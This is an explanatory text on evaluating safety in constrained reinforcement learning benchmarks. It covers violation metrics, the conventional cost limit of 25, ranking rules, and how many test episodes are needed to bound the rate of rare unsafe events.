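Cost rate treats steady and oscillating runs alike because safe episodes offset unsafe ones in the average, even though driving carefully in one episode does not undo a crash in another. Proofs about learning algorithms can have the same flaw, which *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) calls error cancellation. If an agent's policies alternate between exceeding the limit and staying equally far below it, the violations add up to zero, although every second episode is unsafe.

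Adding up only the positive excesses prevents episodes below the cost limit from cancelling out violations in others. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) pointed out that a bound on this stricter sum also bounds the sum with cancellation, but not the reverse. Müller and colleagues trace the problem to the oscillations of Lagrangian-type algorithms, which can continue even when the average of the policies converges to the solution. Their own algorithm damps these oscillations by pulling the penalty weight slightly towards zero at each update and rewarding the policy for staying somewhat random. They prove that the summed excess then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and it still allows violations during training.

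Tomilin and colleagues apply the same idea to benchmark results. Let C(t) be the average episodic cost of the agent's policy after t training steps. Their cumulative violation is

(average of max(C(t) − d, 0) over the whole of training) / d

A value of 0 means that the policy never exceeded the limit. A value of 0.5 means that its excess, averaged over training, was half the limit, or 12.5 when d is 25.

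Cumulative violation and cost rate can rank runs in opposite orders. In the following example, d is 25 and episodes last 1,000 steps. The steady run has a cost of 24 throughout. The oscillating run spends half of training at a cost of 0 and half at 48. The early-spike run has a cost of 100 for the first fifth of training and 0 afterwards.

| Run | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.024 | 0 |
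| Oscillating | 0.024 | 0.46 |
| Early spike | 0.020 | 0.60 |

The early-spike run is the safest of the three by cost rate but the least safe by cumulative violation. Cost rate gives the better ranking if every unsafe step does some harm, such as wear on the wheels, while cumulative violation gives the better ranking if the robot can tolerate 25 unsafe steps per episode but not 100.

Cumulative violation only partly removes the two weaknesses of cost rate. It still averages over training, so making the early-spike run twice as long would halve its score to 0.30. It also penalises oscillation only when the cost crosses the limit, so a run that swings between 30 and 70 scores the same as one that stays at 50. Tomilin and colleagues take C(t) from evaluations of the policy as it develops, whereas cost rate is calculated from the training steps themselves. If a policy acts more cautiously when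 evaluated than when exploring, cumulative violation does not reflect the difference.

Safety during training was measured for four constrained algorithms on the easiest level of eight tasks, with ten seeds each. On Humanoid Velocity, where a two-legged robot has to run without breaking a speed limit, all four finished within the cost limit, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it during training. A table of final results would not show these violations. However, FOCOPS barely learned the task, and it probably stayed within the cost limit because its robot hardly ran and so could not break the speed limit.

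The other algorithms differed in how much safety they gave up for speed of learning. P3O, which raises its cost penalty when the agent breaks the limit, learned fastest on average. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Circle, and on Humanoid Velocity its average excess was larger than the limit. PPO-Lagrangian and PPOPID, its version with Stooke and colleagues' controller, learned at similar speeds on average. PPOPID violated the limit less on every task where either of them did, so the controller seems to work as intended.

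Push and Circle were the only tasks on which every algorithm noticeably exceeded the limit. Tomilin and colleagues explain this by noting that an agent must discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. That is equally true of Goal, where not every algorithm noticeably exceeded the limit, so something else about Push and Circle must contribute.

### Long and short violations

Neither measure described so far depends on how the unsafe steps are arranged within an episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that one long stay in an unsafe region is worse than several brief ones, because it can do more harm and teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies.

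Their measure is called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). Training alternates between collecting a batch of episodes and updating the policy. EMCC is calculated as follows:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
2. For each batch, keep the largest of these values.
3. Average over the batches in one third of training, or over only the worst of them, such as the worst tenth.

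In an episode of 50 steps, ten unsafe steps in a row give a value of 0.20 and ten isolated ones give 0.02, although the cost is 10 in both cases. Reporting each third of training separately also prevents a long safe period at the end from hiding dangerous behavior early on.

Eckel and colleagues tested five algorithms, with three seeds each, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on Circle2D, a small environment of their own. In Circle2D, the agent starts to the right of a circular unsafe region with the highest reward at its centre. The best safe route goes around the region and into a corridor that cuts into it from the left. Harder levels add more cutouts, where a cautious agent can get stuck.

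On the hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, which constrains the tail average, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, which correspond to stays of 10 and 25 steps. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely, but CPO's final policy was less safe. Its average cost was 8.28, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's was 0.01.

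The Goal task shows more clearly what EMCC adds. CPO's cost rate there was 0.01, or about 10 unsafe steps per episode, well within the limit of 25. Yet its EMCC, taken over the worst tenth of batches, was 0.19 in the last third of training. In an episode of 1,000 steps, that is a single stay of about 190 steps. The robot sometimes got stuck in a hazard, but the cost rate alone would suggest only brief, occasional contact.

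A low EMCC does not show that an agent is safe. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the unsafe region. On two of these levels, its final policy had an average cost of 9.00 and exceeded the limit of 5 in every episode. Yet its EMCC late in training was 0.18 or 0.19, the lowest of any algorithm on those levels. Nine steps out of 50 is 0.18, so the EMCC reflects a quick crossing in every episode. Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

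Some of the comparisons also favour algorithms that reuse stored experience. The three algorithms of this kind, including WCSAC, collected one episode per batch, while CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20. The largest value among ten episodes tends to be higher than the value for a single episode, so identical behaviour gives CPO a worse score. CPO still scored better on Circle2D, which strengthens that result. However, the difference in batch size weakens the result on Safety-Gymnasium's Circle task, where TRPO-Lagrangian had a late EMCC of 0.58 and SAC-Lag had 0.21, even though SAC-Lag's cost rate was almost twice as high. Equal batch sizes would make the comparison fair.

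### When every policy must be safe

Cost rate, cumulative violation and EMCC all measure how unsafe training was. A stricter approach is to require that every policy the agent runs while learning satisfies the constraint. If π_n is the policy in episode n, the requirement is

J_c(π_n) ≤ d for every n

A training run that is safe in every episode has a cumulative violation of 0, and its expected cost rate is also within the limit. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent may perform its task poorly while it learns, but it has to be safe in every episode.

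*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that its method meets the requirement under certain assumptions. The agent does not know exactly how the robot responds to its actions, so the method samples several possible models of the robot's motion. Before each episode, it simulates candidate policies in all these models and accepts a policy only if every model predicts a cost below d by a set margin. If at least one model is close to reality, the margin covers the remaining error, and the true expected cost is at most d. This bound holds for all episodes at once with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With δ = 5 per cent, there is at least a 90 per cent chance that no policy used during training has an expected cost above d.

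The guarantee covers expected cost, and Vignola and colleagues state that the cost of a single episode may still exceed d. With a limit of 25, policies like those of the grazing agent and the stuck agent would both satisfy the requirement throughout training.

The proof also requires the designer to have an initial model of the robot with a known bound on its error. At least one policy must be safe, by some margin, under every motion model that the bound allows. Vignola and colleagues argue that without assumptions of this kind nobody could certify any policy as safe. The guarantee therefore covers only an agent that starts out safe and improves from there, not one that has to discover the danger for itself, as agents do in most benchmark runs.

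The theorem also requires far more models than the experiments used. If four numbers describe the robot's state, the bound on the initial model's error is 2 in the theorem's units, and δ is 5 per cent, the formula requires at least 8,900 models, and more as the required accuracy rises. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their simulations of a swinging pendulum and of a pole on a cart. The method in their main simulations also draws the motion afresh at every step, which the theorem does not cover. Judged by the average over a handful of evaluation runs, the method still kept within the limit in every episode, while a version that planned with only the average model broke the limit on both tasks.

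They also tested the approach on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a target behind some tyres. Cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a hard crash counted for more than a light touch, and the limit allowed minor contact. The car started from 25,000 recorded steps of safe driving, about seven minutes at 60 decisions per second, and then learned over 75 episodes. In three repetitions, the average cost stayed within the limit and the reward improved. They acknowledge that the theorems do not apply to this version, which used five neural networks as its motion models. The test is still more direct evidence about learning on a real machine than a simulated run of 500 million steps, the length used in CRAX. A run that long would take the car 96 days of continuous driving.

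The method of Wendl and colleagues relies on a fallback policy that is already known to be safe. At every step, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a cautious estimate of the cost still to come if the fallback takes over after the next action. If the sum reaches the limit, the fallback takes over immediately, before that action. With a limit of 25 and a cost so far of 15, for example, the learning policy may act when the estimate is 8, but not when it is 12. This lets the agent try actions that the fallback would never take, as long as the sum stays below the limit.

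Another approach limits how much each update can change the policy. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lets each update cover at most half of the cautiously estimated distance to the limit. The guarantee also applies to the slightly altered policies that the algorithm runs to find out which changes help. It holds with probability at least 1 − Tδ over T updates, so 95 per cent confidence over 1,000 updates requires a δ of at most 0.00005.

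*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) goes further and requires every policy used in learning to avoid unsafe states at all times. Halting each trial just before the robot reaches danger does not meet this requirement, because the policy must be able to stay safe indefinitely without being stopped. The policy must therefore avoid infeasible states as well as unsafe ones.

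## How the cost limit decides who passes

Whether a trained policy passes depends on the cost limit d as well as on the policy, and on these benchmarks d is very often 25. Safety Gym returns a cost at every step but sets no limit, because Ray and colleagues thought the system's designer should choose it. In their own experiments, they used 25 for every robot, task and level without explaining why.

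Later work kept the same cost limit. In *OmniSafe*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested their library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium with a target cost of 25. Tomilin and colleagues use 25 for all eight CRAX tasks, including four that have no counterpart in the older suites.

How strict 25 is depends on the environment. The OmniSafe results include the average cost of PPO, which ignores safety:

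| Environment | PPO's average cost | Reduction needed to reach 25 |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 55.7 | 55% |
| CarGoal1 | 58.1 | 57% |
| PointGoal2 | 159.3 | 84% |
| CarButton1 | 374.0 | 93% |
| Humanoid Velocity | 960.4 | 97% |

### Just under and just over

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it. If two agents stay within the limit and trained for the same number of steps, one dominates the other when it does at least as well on both return and cost rate and better on at least one.

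A tiny difference in cost can therefore decide a comparison. On the easiest level of CRAX's Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 34.3 and an average cost of 24.9 per episode, while FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 and an average cost of 25.1. Tomilin and colleagues count FOCOPS as unsafe, so PPO-Lagrangian beats it even though FOCOPS's return was 8 per cent higher.

Close calls like this are common because constrained algorithms push the cost towards the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, lowers its penalty weight whenever the cost is below d, so a well-tuned agent's cost tends to end up just above or below 25. Tomilin and colleagues also varied four general learning settings of FOCOPS on the same Goal task, one at a time. All nine variants had average costs between 24.8 and 25.2, so they are equally safe for any practical purpose, but the three with costs above 25 fail.

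One remedy is to train with a slightly lower limit than the test uses, say 23 for a test at 25. Small errors in meeting the training limit then rarely change whether the agent passes, although it earns slightly less return.

### The 2019 baselines

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on the 18 Safety Gym environments that contain unsafe objects, with three seeds per environment and settings tuned by hand. Returns and costs differ in scale between environments, so they compared each result with PPO's in the same environment:

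normalised return = J_r / J_r(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / (J_c(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

A violation of 0 means that the agent met the limit. The averages over all 18 environments were:

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
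| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

For averages like these, Ray and colleagues relax the rule and accept a violation "within noise of zero", but do not say how much noise to allow. Both Lagrangian methods roughly meet this standard. Neither dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

CPO fails under the rule, so it ranks below an agent that meets the cost limit but gets no return. The rule does not account for how much safer CPO was than PPO. On the six environments with the Point robot, CPO matched PPO's return (1.005) with about a third of its excess cost (0.353), an improvement that a designer who currently runs PPO might well want.

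Averaging can hide a failure in a single environment. PPO-Lagrangian's average violation of 0.026 corresponds to a total of 0.468 over the 18 environments. It may have exceeded the limit slightly in many of them, or met the limit in 17 and exceeded it by almost half as much as PPO did in the last. In the second case, if PPO's cost in that environment were 225, PPO-Lagrangian's would be about 119.

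Averaged returns have the same problem. PPO-Lagrangian's 0.24 is the average of 0.348 for Point, 0.373 for Car and 0.0 for Doggo. An agent that earned about a quarter of PPO's return with every robot would have the same score. Ray and colleagues also publish the averages for each robot, so readers can see the failure on Doggo.

The normalisation also gives the least weight to violations in the environments where PPO is most dangerous. An average cost of 35 exceeds the limit by 10, which means ten extra unsafe steps. This excess counts as a violation of 0.33 where PPO's cost is 55, but only 0.03 where PPO's cost is 375.

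### What a cost of 25 stands for

CRAX episodes range from 200 steps in Reach, where a robot arm has to touch a target, to 2,000 in Push. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 25 allows unsafe behaviour for up to an eighth of an episode in Reach and an eightieth in Push.

The steps also differ in duration, lasting 0.008 seconds for CRAX's Point robot and 0.02 seconds for the arm. At a cost of 1 per step, one second in a hazard adds 125 to the total cost with the shorter step and 50 with the longer one. Making the simulation step 2.5 times as long would therefore loosen the limit by the same factor, even if the robot followed the same path.

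Graded costs also change what the limit means. *Learn With Imagination* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets the cost of each step inside a hazard to the hazard's radius minus the robot's distance from the centre. A robot parked at the centre of a hazard of radius 0.3 would exceed a limit of 25 after 84 steps, compared with 26 steps under Safety Gym's rule, which adds a cost of 1 per step.

Sun and colleagues use a limit of 0, where this difference hardly matters because any robot that enters a hazard fails under both rules. They train the robot with a safety filter that corrects unsafe actions, then test it without the filter and report an average cost near zero. If the limit is applied strictly, an agent with a cost just above zero fails, as does one with a cost of 200. A limit of 0 suits dangers that nobody would accept even once, but papers that use it need to report how large the remaining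 cost is.

Some algorithms end an episode when its cost reaches the limit. Ji and colleagues note in the OmniSafe paper that some of these algorithms therefore have a cost of exactly 25.00. If no episode can cost more than 25, an average of 25.00 means that practically every episode reached the limit. Such an agent satisfies the constraint J_c ≤ 25, but its cost might have kept rising if the episodes had continued.

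### When papers choose other limits

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, set the limit at 40 on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. Their method, ITES, has one policy that picks nearby subgoals and another that steers towards them. These are their results on PointGoal1, with the verdict under each limit:

| Method | Return | Average cost | Limit of 40 | Limit of 25 |
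|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 19.6 | 32.8 | pass | fail |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 15.8 | 56.2 | fail | fail |
| FOCOPS | 15.0 | 33.7 | pass | fail |
| CUP | 14.4 | 19.0 | pass | pass |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 13.0 | 25.8 | pass | fail |
| SafeDreamer | 12.0 | 10.3 | pass | pass |

ITES has the highest return among the agents that pass at 40. At 25 it fails, and CUP, another constrained algorithm, comes first.

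The agents may have trained for different cost limits. The costs of FOCOPS, CUP and PPO-Lagrangian match those in the OmniSafe paper to the second decimal, including the standard deviations, so these three agents probably trained towards a limit of 25 while ITES trained towards 40. A higher limit lets an agent take more shortcuts, which may explain some of ITES's lead on PointGoal1. Its lead on CarGoal1 is more convincing, because it had the highest return there with an average cost of 21.7, which is within both limits.

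In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) use a cost limit of 5 for tasks with a speed limit, 10 for navigation and 0.01 for simulated driving. In the driving tasks, a collision adds 10 to the cost, so a limit of 0.01 allows one collision in 1,000 drives. In 2,000 test drives through an intersection, their agent collided 12 times and left the road twice. Its average cost was 0.07, seven times the limit, and the four other agents they tested did worse.

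All five agents exceed the cost limit, so the ranking rule cannot separate them. Li and colleagues compare the numbers of collisions instead, which is more informative here. They set the limit this low so that the agents would keep trying to reduce cost throughout training.

### Passing by doing very little

An agent can also pass while making hardly any progress on its task, as PPO-Lagrangian did with Doggo. TRPO-Lagrangian did little better, with a normalised return of 0.054, and both had violations of about 0.02. CPO had a return of 0.552 but a violation of 1.065. Under the ranking rule, both Lagrangian agents place above CPO if their small violations count as noise.

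Ray and colleagues interpret the Doggo results as a failure to learn safe walking. PPO earned high returns with the same robot, so walking itself was possible. The averages do not show whether the constrained robots stood still, fell over or wandered without making progress.

In another experiment, inactivity clearly explains the low costs. Gorbov and colleagues gave a four-legged robot 500 steps to walk around a C-shaped wall, with a cost of 1 for each step too close to a wall and a limit of 25. CUP, SafeDreamer and FOCOPS had average costs of 6.8, 13 and 19.4, but none of them reached the goal, and Gorbov and colleagues attribute the low costs mainly to robots that stayed where they were. The reward depended on the straight-line distance to the goal, so a robot had to give up reward for a while to get around the wall, and these agents did not learn to do so. ITES reached the goal in 88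 per cent of test episodes at an average cost of 15.2, so the task was possible within the limit.

A robot can also move without ever getting near the danger. Li and colleagues found that none of the algorithms they compared with their own could make a humanoid walk fast enough to break the speed limit. These agents had costs close to zero, but they had not learned to control their speed.

The hardest level of CRAX's Spider Lift task shows how the cost limit affects a ranking. A six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground. PPO had a return of 15.6 and a cost of 135.9. The safe agents all had costs below 2, and the highest return among them was P3O's 0.1, so P3O counts as the winner.

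Reporting a success rate next to the cost makes it easy to spot agents that stay under the cost limit but rarely complete the task. A benchmark could also require a minimum return, such as a tenth of PPO's, before an agent can pass. That threshold would be as arbitrary as the cost limit of 25, but it would exclude both Lagrangian agents on Doggo and every safe agent on the hardest level of Spider Lift.

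### Limits that do not bind

A limit is binding if an agent trained without regard to cost would break it. If the limit is not binding, staying within it is no evidence that an algorithm handles constraints well. Tomilin and colleagues found that the limit was not binding on two tasks at CRAX's easiest level. In Humanoid Height, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling, and PPO, which ignores cost, finished with an average cost of 20.2. In Walker Pathway, a two-legged robot has to avoid stepping in hazards, and PPO's cost was 15.0. The four constrained algorithms whose training they examined never exceeded the limit on either task, so these results can only be used to compare the algorithms' returns.

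PPO had the highest return of any safe agent on this level of Humanoid Height and on the middle level of Walker Pathway, where its cost was 21.8. PPO ignores cost, but it has two wins in CRAX's summary table, as many as PPO-Lagrangian.

Whether a cost limit constrains an agent also depends on the learning algorithm. SAC ignores cost, as PPO does, but learns from stored experience. It exceeded a cost of 25 on the same level of Humanoid Height where PPO did not. Benchmark designers should test a limit with several unconstrained algorithms before relying on it. Safety Gym's normalised violation also fails when PPO stays within the limit, because the metric divides by PPO's excess cost and there is none.

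On the easiest level of Humanoid Height, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 2,793, compared with PPO's 5,230. This is puzzling because if PPO-Lagrangian's cost never exceeds the limit, its penalty weight should stay at zero and it should behave like PPO. One possible explanation is that CRAX adjusts the weight by comparing the cost per step with the limit of 25 divided by the full episode length, which is 0.025 in this task. A humanoid that falls after 200 steps with a total cost of 10 is within the limit for the episode, but its cost per step is 0.05, twice the allowance. The penalty weight would then rise, and the agent would train under a stricter limit than the one in the final test.

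### Wins and safe percentages in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues summarise eight tasks at three levels, 24 combinations in all. An algorithm wins a combination if it has the highest return among those with a cost below 25. The last two columns below use the same published averages with a looser limit, under which any cost up to 26.0 counts as safe.

| Algorithm | Wins | Safe | Wins, up to 26.0 | Safe, up to 26.0 |
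|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with cost subtracted | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 1 | 100% |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% | 1 | 92% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 8 | 79% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 5 | 92% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 5 | 79% |

P3O has the most wins and PPO-Lagrangian is safe most often under either test. Allowing one extra unit of cost changes the winner in three of the 24 combinations. It also gives CRPO as many wins as FOCOPS and raises the share of combinations in which CRPO is safe from 58 to 79 per cent. CRPO often finishes very close to the limit of 25 because it improves return while the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces cost otherwise.

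Two of CRPO's failures have a printed cost of exactly 25.0. CRAX requires a cost below 25, but Safety Gym's constraint also allows exactly 25, so CRPO would pass in both cases under that rule unless the printed costs were rounded down. One of these failures decided the winner on the hardest level of Reach. CRPO had a return of 140.0 and FOCOPS 125.4, but FOCOPS won because its cost was 24.2.

The count of wins also ignores how large each win was. P3O's eight wins include its return of 0.1 on Spider Lift and the easiest level of Walker Pathway, where the limit does not bind and P3O beat PPOSauté by 9,137 to 9,095. The separate returns and costs show more clearly how useful an algorithm is, though 24 pairs of numbers are harder to take in than two.

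### One limit or many

To see how much the limit matters, Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15 and 35. It adapted to the new limits in all environments. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it to 35 increased it. This makes sense if an agent takes its most valuable shortcuts under a low limit and can add only less valuable ones under a higher limit. They tested only PPO-Lagrangian this way, so the experiment cannot show whether the ranking of algorithms would change at 15 or 35.

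The best argument for a fixed limit is that readers can compare results across papers if every paper uses 25 and the same cost rule. Researchers also cannot then pick the limit that favours their own method. On PointGoal1, lowering the limit from 40 to 25 changed which method won.

A fixed limit also makes sense when it expresses a real requirement. If a robot's wheels can tolerate 25 steps on rough ground per trip, its designer needs to know which agents stay within 25. This doesn't justify 25 as a benchmark's limit, because nobody derived that number from a requirement. A limit on average cost is also the wrong kind for a danger that does its harm on first contact, because an average cost of 25 gives almost no information about how often the robot enters a hazard.

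The alternative is to train each algorithm under several limits, such as 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100, and plot the return against the cost each agent achieves. Readers can then see which algorithm has the highest return at the cost their application allows. Chen and colleagues compared their methods this way on the plane with five obstacles, by varying the weight on safety. Agents with costs of 24.9 and 25.1 would appear next to each other on such a plot, and a robot that does nothing would appear at the bottom, with low cost and no return.

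The curves for two algorithms may cross if one is better under strict limits and the other under loose ones. Neither is then better overall, which makes a single ranking difficult, but knowing this helps someone choose between them.

The main drawback of testing several limits is computing time. With five limits, the two-week CRAX comparison would take about ten weeks, and the same comparison in Safety-Gymnasium would take nearly five years. A faster compromise would be to keep the limit of 25 for the full comparison and add one stricter and one looser limit on a few tasks. Researchers would first need to check that PPO exceeds each limit and that at least one agent can meet it while still doing its task.

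## How many test episodes a rare danger needs

Once training stops, the policy is fixed, and in each test episode it either enters an unsafe region or does not. Testing it for n episodes is therefore like tossing a biased coin n times, with an unknown probability p of landing on "entry" each time.

An agent that takes the short route past the lava in the gridworld example has a 3.9 per cent chance (p) of entering the lava in each episode. The chance that n episodes contain no entry is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a researcher who runs 10 test episodes has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no entries, and one who runs 50 has a 13 per cent chance.

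### What a clean test rules out

A clean test does rule out large values of p, because they would make the result too unlikely. The usual threshold for "too unlikely" is 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Test episodes | Chance of no entry if p = 3.9% | Upper bound after no entries | 3/n |
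|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 25.9% | 30% |
| 50 | 13% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 128 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The 95 per cent confidence is a property of the procedure. Someone who always states this bound after a clean test will state a false one in at most 5 per cent of tests, whatever p is. Other procedures give slightly different numbers. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, uses two-sided Wilson intervals for its ten trials per task. With a count of 0 out of 10, the interval for the true rate extends up to 28 per cent.

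A designer can also use the formula to work out how many episodes a test needs. It takes 59 clean episodes to show that p is at most 5 per cent, 299 to show that it is at most 1 per cent, and 2,995 to show that it is at most 0.1 per cent.

If the agent entered no unsafe region in any of the 128 test episodes that Tomilin and colleagues use, the results would just about support a limit of 25 on average cost. The upper bound on the chance of entry in an episode would be 2.3 per cent. Each episode has 1,000 steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, so this bound would cap the average cost at about 23.

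All of this requires independent episodes. If the policy and the simulator are deterministic, a thousand runs of one layout give no more information than one run. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, makes a similar point about tests on unfamiliar objects, where the number of different objects matters rather than the number of attempts.

### When some episodes go wrong

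Suppose a policy enters a hazard in 5 of 128 test episodes, or 3.9 per cent. The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval extends the reasoning for clean tests to any count k. Its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer entries would have a probability of 2.5 per cent, and its lower end is the value at which k or more entries would have that probability. For 5 entries in 128 episodes, the interval runs from 1.3 to 8.9 per cent. For 39 in 1,000, it narrows to 2.8–5.3 per cent.

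Software finds both ends from the beta distribution. If B(a; x, y) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters x and y has a share a of its probability, then

lower end = B(0.025; k, n − k + 1)

upper end = B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)

When k is 0, the lower end is 0. The more familiar interval, the measured rate plus or minus two standard errors, is unreliable for rare events. When k is 0, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the policy has been proved safe. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) reject such normal approximations for this reason in *CORE-RL* and use the exact bound.

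One study tested fixed policies on Safety-Gymnasium with 10,000 episodes each, an unusually large number. An episode counted as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or if its cost exceeded 100. The constrained agents had trained with a limit of 25 on average cost. To pass, a policy needed an upper bound of at most 5 per cent on its failure probability. TRPO-Lagrangian passed on the Point robot's Goal task, with a measured failure rate of 2.87 per cent and an upper bound of 3.28 per cent. It did not pass on the Car robot's Goal task, because its measured rate was 4.60 per cent but its upper bound was 5.10 per cent.

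Under this rule, a policy passes only if the test shows that it is safe enough. With 1,000 episodes and a one-sided 95 per cent confidence bound, a policy can have at most 38 failures and still pass a 5 per cent threshold. A policy with 45 failures may well have a true failure rate below 5 per cent, but the test has not shown that it does.

### Telling two policies apart

Comparing two policies takes more episodes than bounding one, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose one policy enters a hazard in 3.9 per cent of episodes and another in 2 per cent. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the standard approximation is

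n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

per policy. The bracket is 0.0571 and the squared difference is 0.000361, so n is about 1,240. With 128 episodes per policy, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 15 per cent, although one policy is nearly twice as dangerous as the other.

Telling similar policies apart can take an impractical number of episodes. On the Point robot's Goal task, GS and colleagues measured a cost above 100 in 2.02 per cent of episodes for PPO-Lagrangian and 2.09 per cent for TRPO-Lagrangian. If those were the true rates, distinguishing them would take about 645,000 episodes per policy. The sensible conclusion is that the two are equally safe on this measure.

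Running 1,240 episodes is practical in a simulator. At 1,000 steps each, they total 1.24 million steps, about an eighth of a 10-million-step training run and 0.25 per cent of a run in CRAX. Running that many on a physical robot is harder. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* mentions an example with 20 trials per policy, in which a policy whose success rate is 18 points lower still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the better one.

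Testing both policies on the same layouts can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. The comparison then depends only on layouts where one policy succeeds and the other fails. In the best case, the safer policy fails only where the other also fails, so they disagree in 1.9 per cent of episodes, and about 410 shared layouts are enough instead of 1,240 episodes for each policy. If their failures are unrelated, sharing layouts does not reduce the number of episodes needed.

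*Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses paired scenarios to test whether a robot team that communicates less is still good enough. It accepts a policy if, after allowing for uncertainty, its success rate is at most five percentage points below the reference. That margin may suit task success, but it would be far too wide for a rare danger, because a policy with a 6 per cent probability of entering an unsafe region could count as no worse than one with a 2 per cent probability.

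Researchers can also stop early if they use a sequential test, which is designed for checking results repeatedly. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents one that ends the comparison as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Recalculating an ordinary confidence interval after every episode and stopping once it looks favourable is not valid, because each check is another chance of a false result. Even with a sequential test, detecting a small difference takes many episodes.

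### Averages with a long tail

Average cost can be harder to estimate than entry probability. The stuck agent described earlier averages 25 only because it has a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40. In a test of 128 episodes, each stuck episode adds 7.8 to the measured average, so the agent scores 23.4 or less if it gets stuck at most three times. This happens in 60 per cent of such tests. An agent that gets stuck in 4 per cent of episodes has a true average of 40, well over the limit, but still passes about a quarter of the time.

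The number of episodes needed depends on the variance of the episodic cost. Estimating the mean cost with a standard error of 1 unit takes about 2,400 episodes for the mixed agent, about 24,000 for the stuck agent, and one for the grazing agent, whose cost never varies.

A training curve hides these differences. Each point usually averages many episodes, often from several training runs, and plotting software may also smooth neighbouring points, so the curve can look steady even when a few very bad episodes account for most of the cost. The spread within a small test isn't a reliable warning either. In about 4 per cent of 128-episode tests, the stuck agent never gets stuck, so its measured average and standard error are both zero.

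Bounds that hold for any distribution avoid this problem but are very loose. GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the number of episodes, the confidence level and the range of possible values. For a PPO agent with an average return of 26.5 over 10,000 episodes, the inequality guarantees only a true average above −273.5. The gap of 300 corresponds to an assumed range of about 20,000 for the return. Episodic cost has a narrower range, from 0 to 1,000 in Safety Gym, but an agent that incurred no cost would still need about 2,400 episodes to bring the Hoeffding bound on its average cost below 25, compared with 119 for the argument from entry probability.

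### Choosing a checkpoint uses up its episodes

During training, researchers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and often keep the one with the best score. That score is biased in the policy's favor because it partly reflects luck in testing.

Suppose training produces 20 checkpoints, each with a 2.3 per cent chance of entering an unsafe region in any episode, and the researcher tests each one on 128 episodes. Each checkpoint has a 5 per cent chance of completing its test with no entries. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the researcher keeps that checkpoint and reports the bound for a test with no entries, the 95 per cent confidence no longer applies.

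Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes corrects for the luck that helped it get chosen, because the new layouts and random draws played no part in the choice. But if the researcher dislikes the new result and picks another checkpoint, the second test has become part of the selection too.

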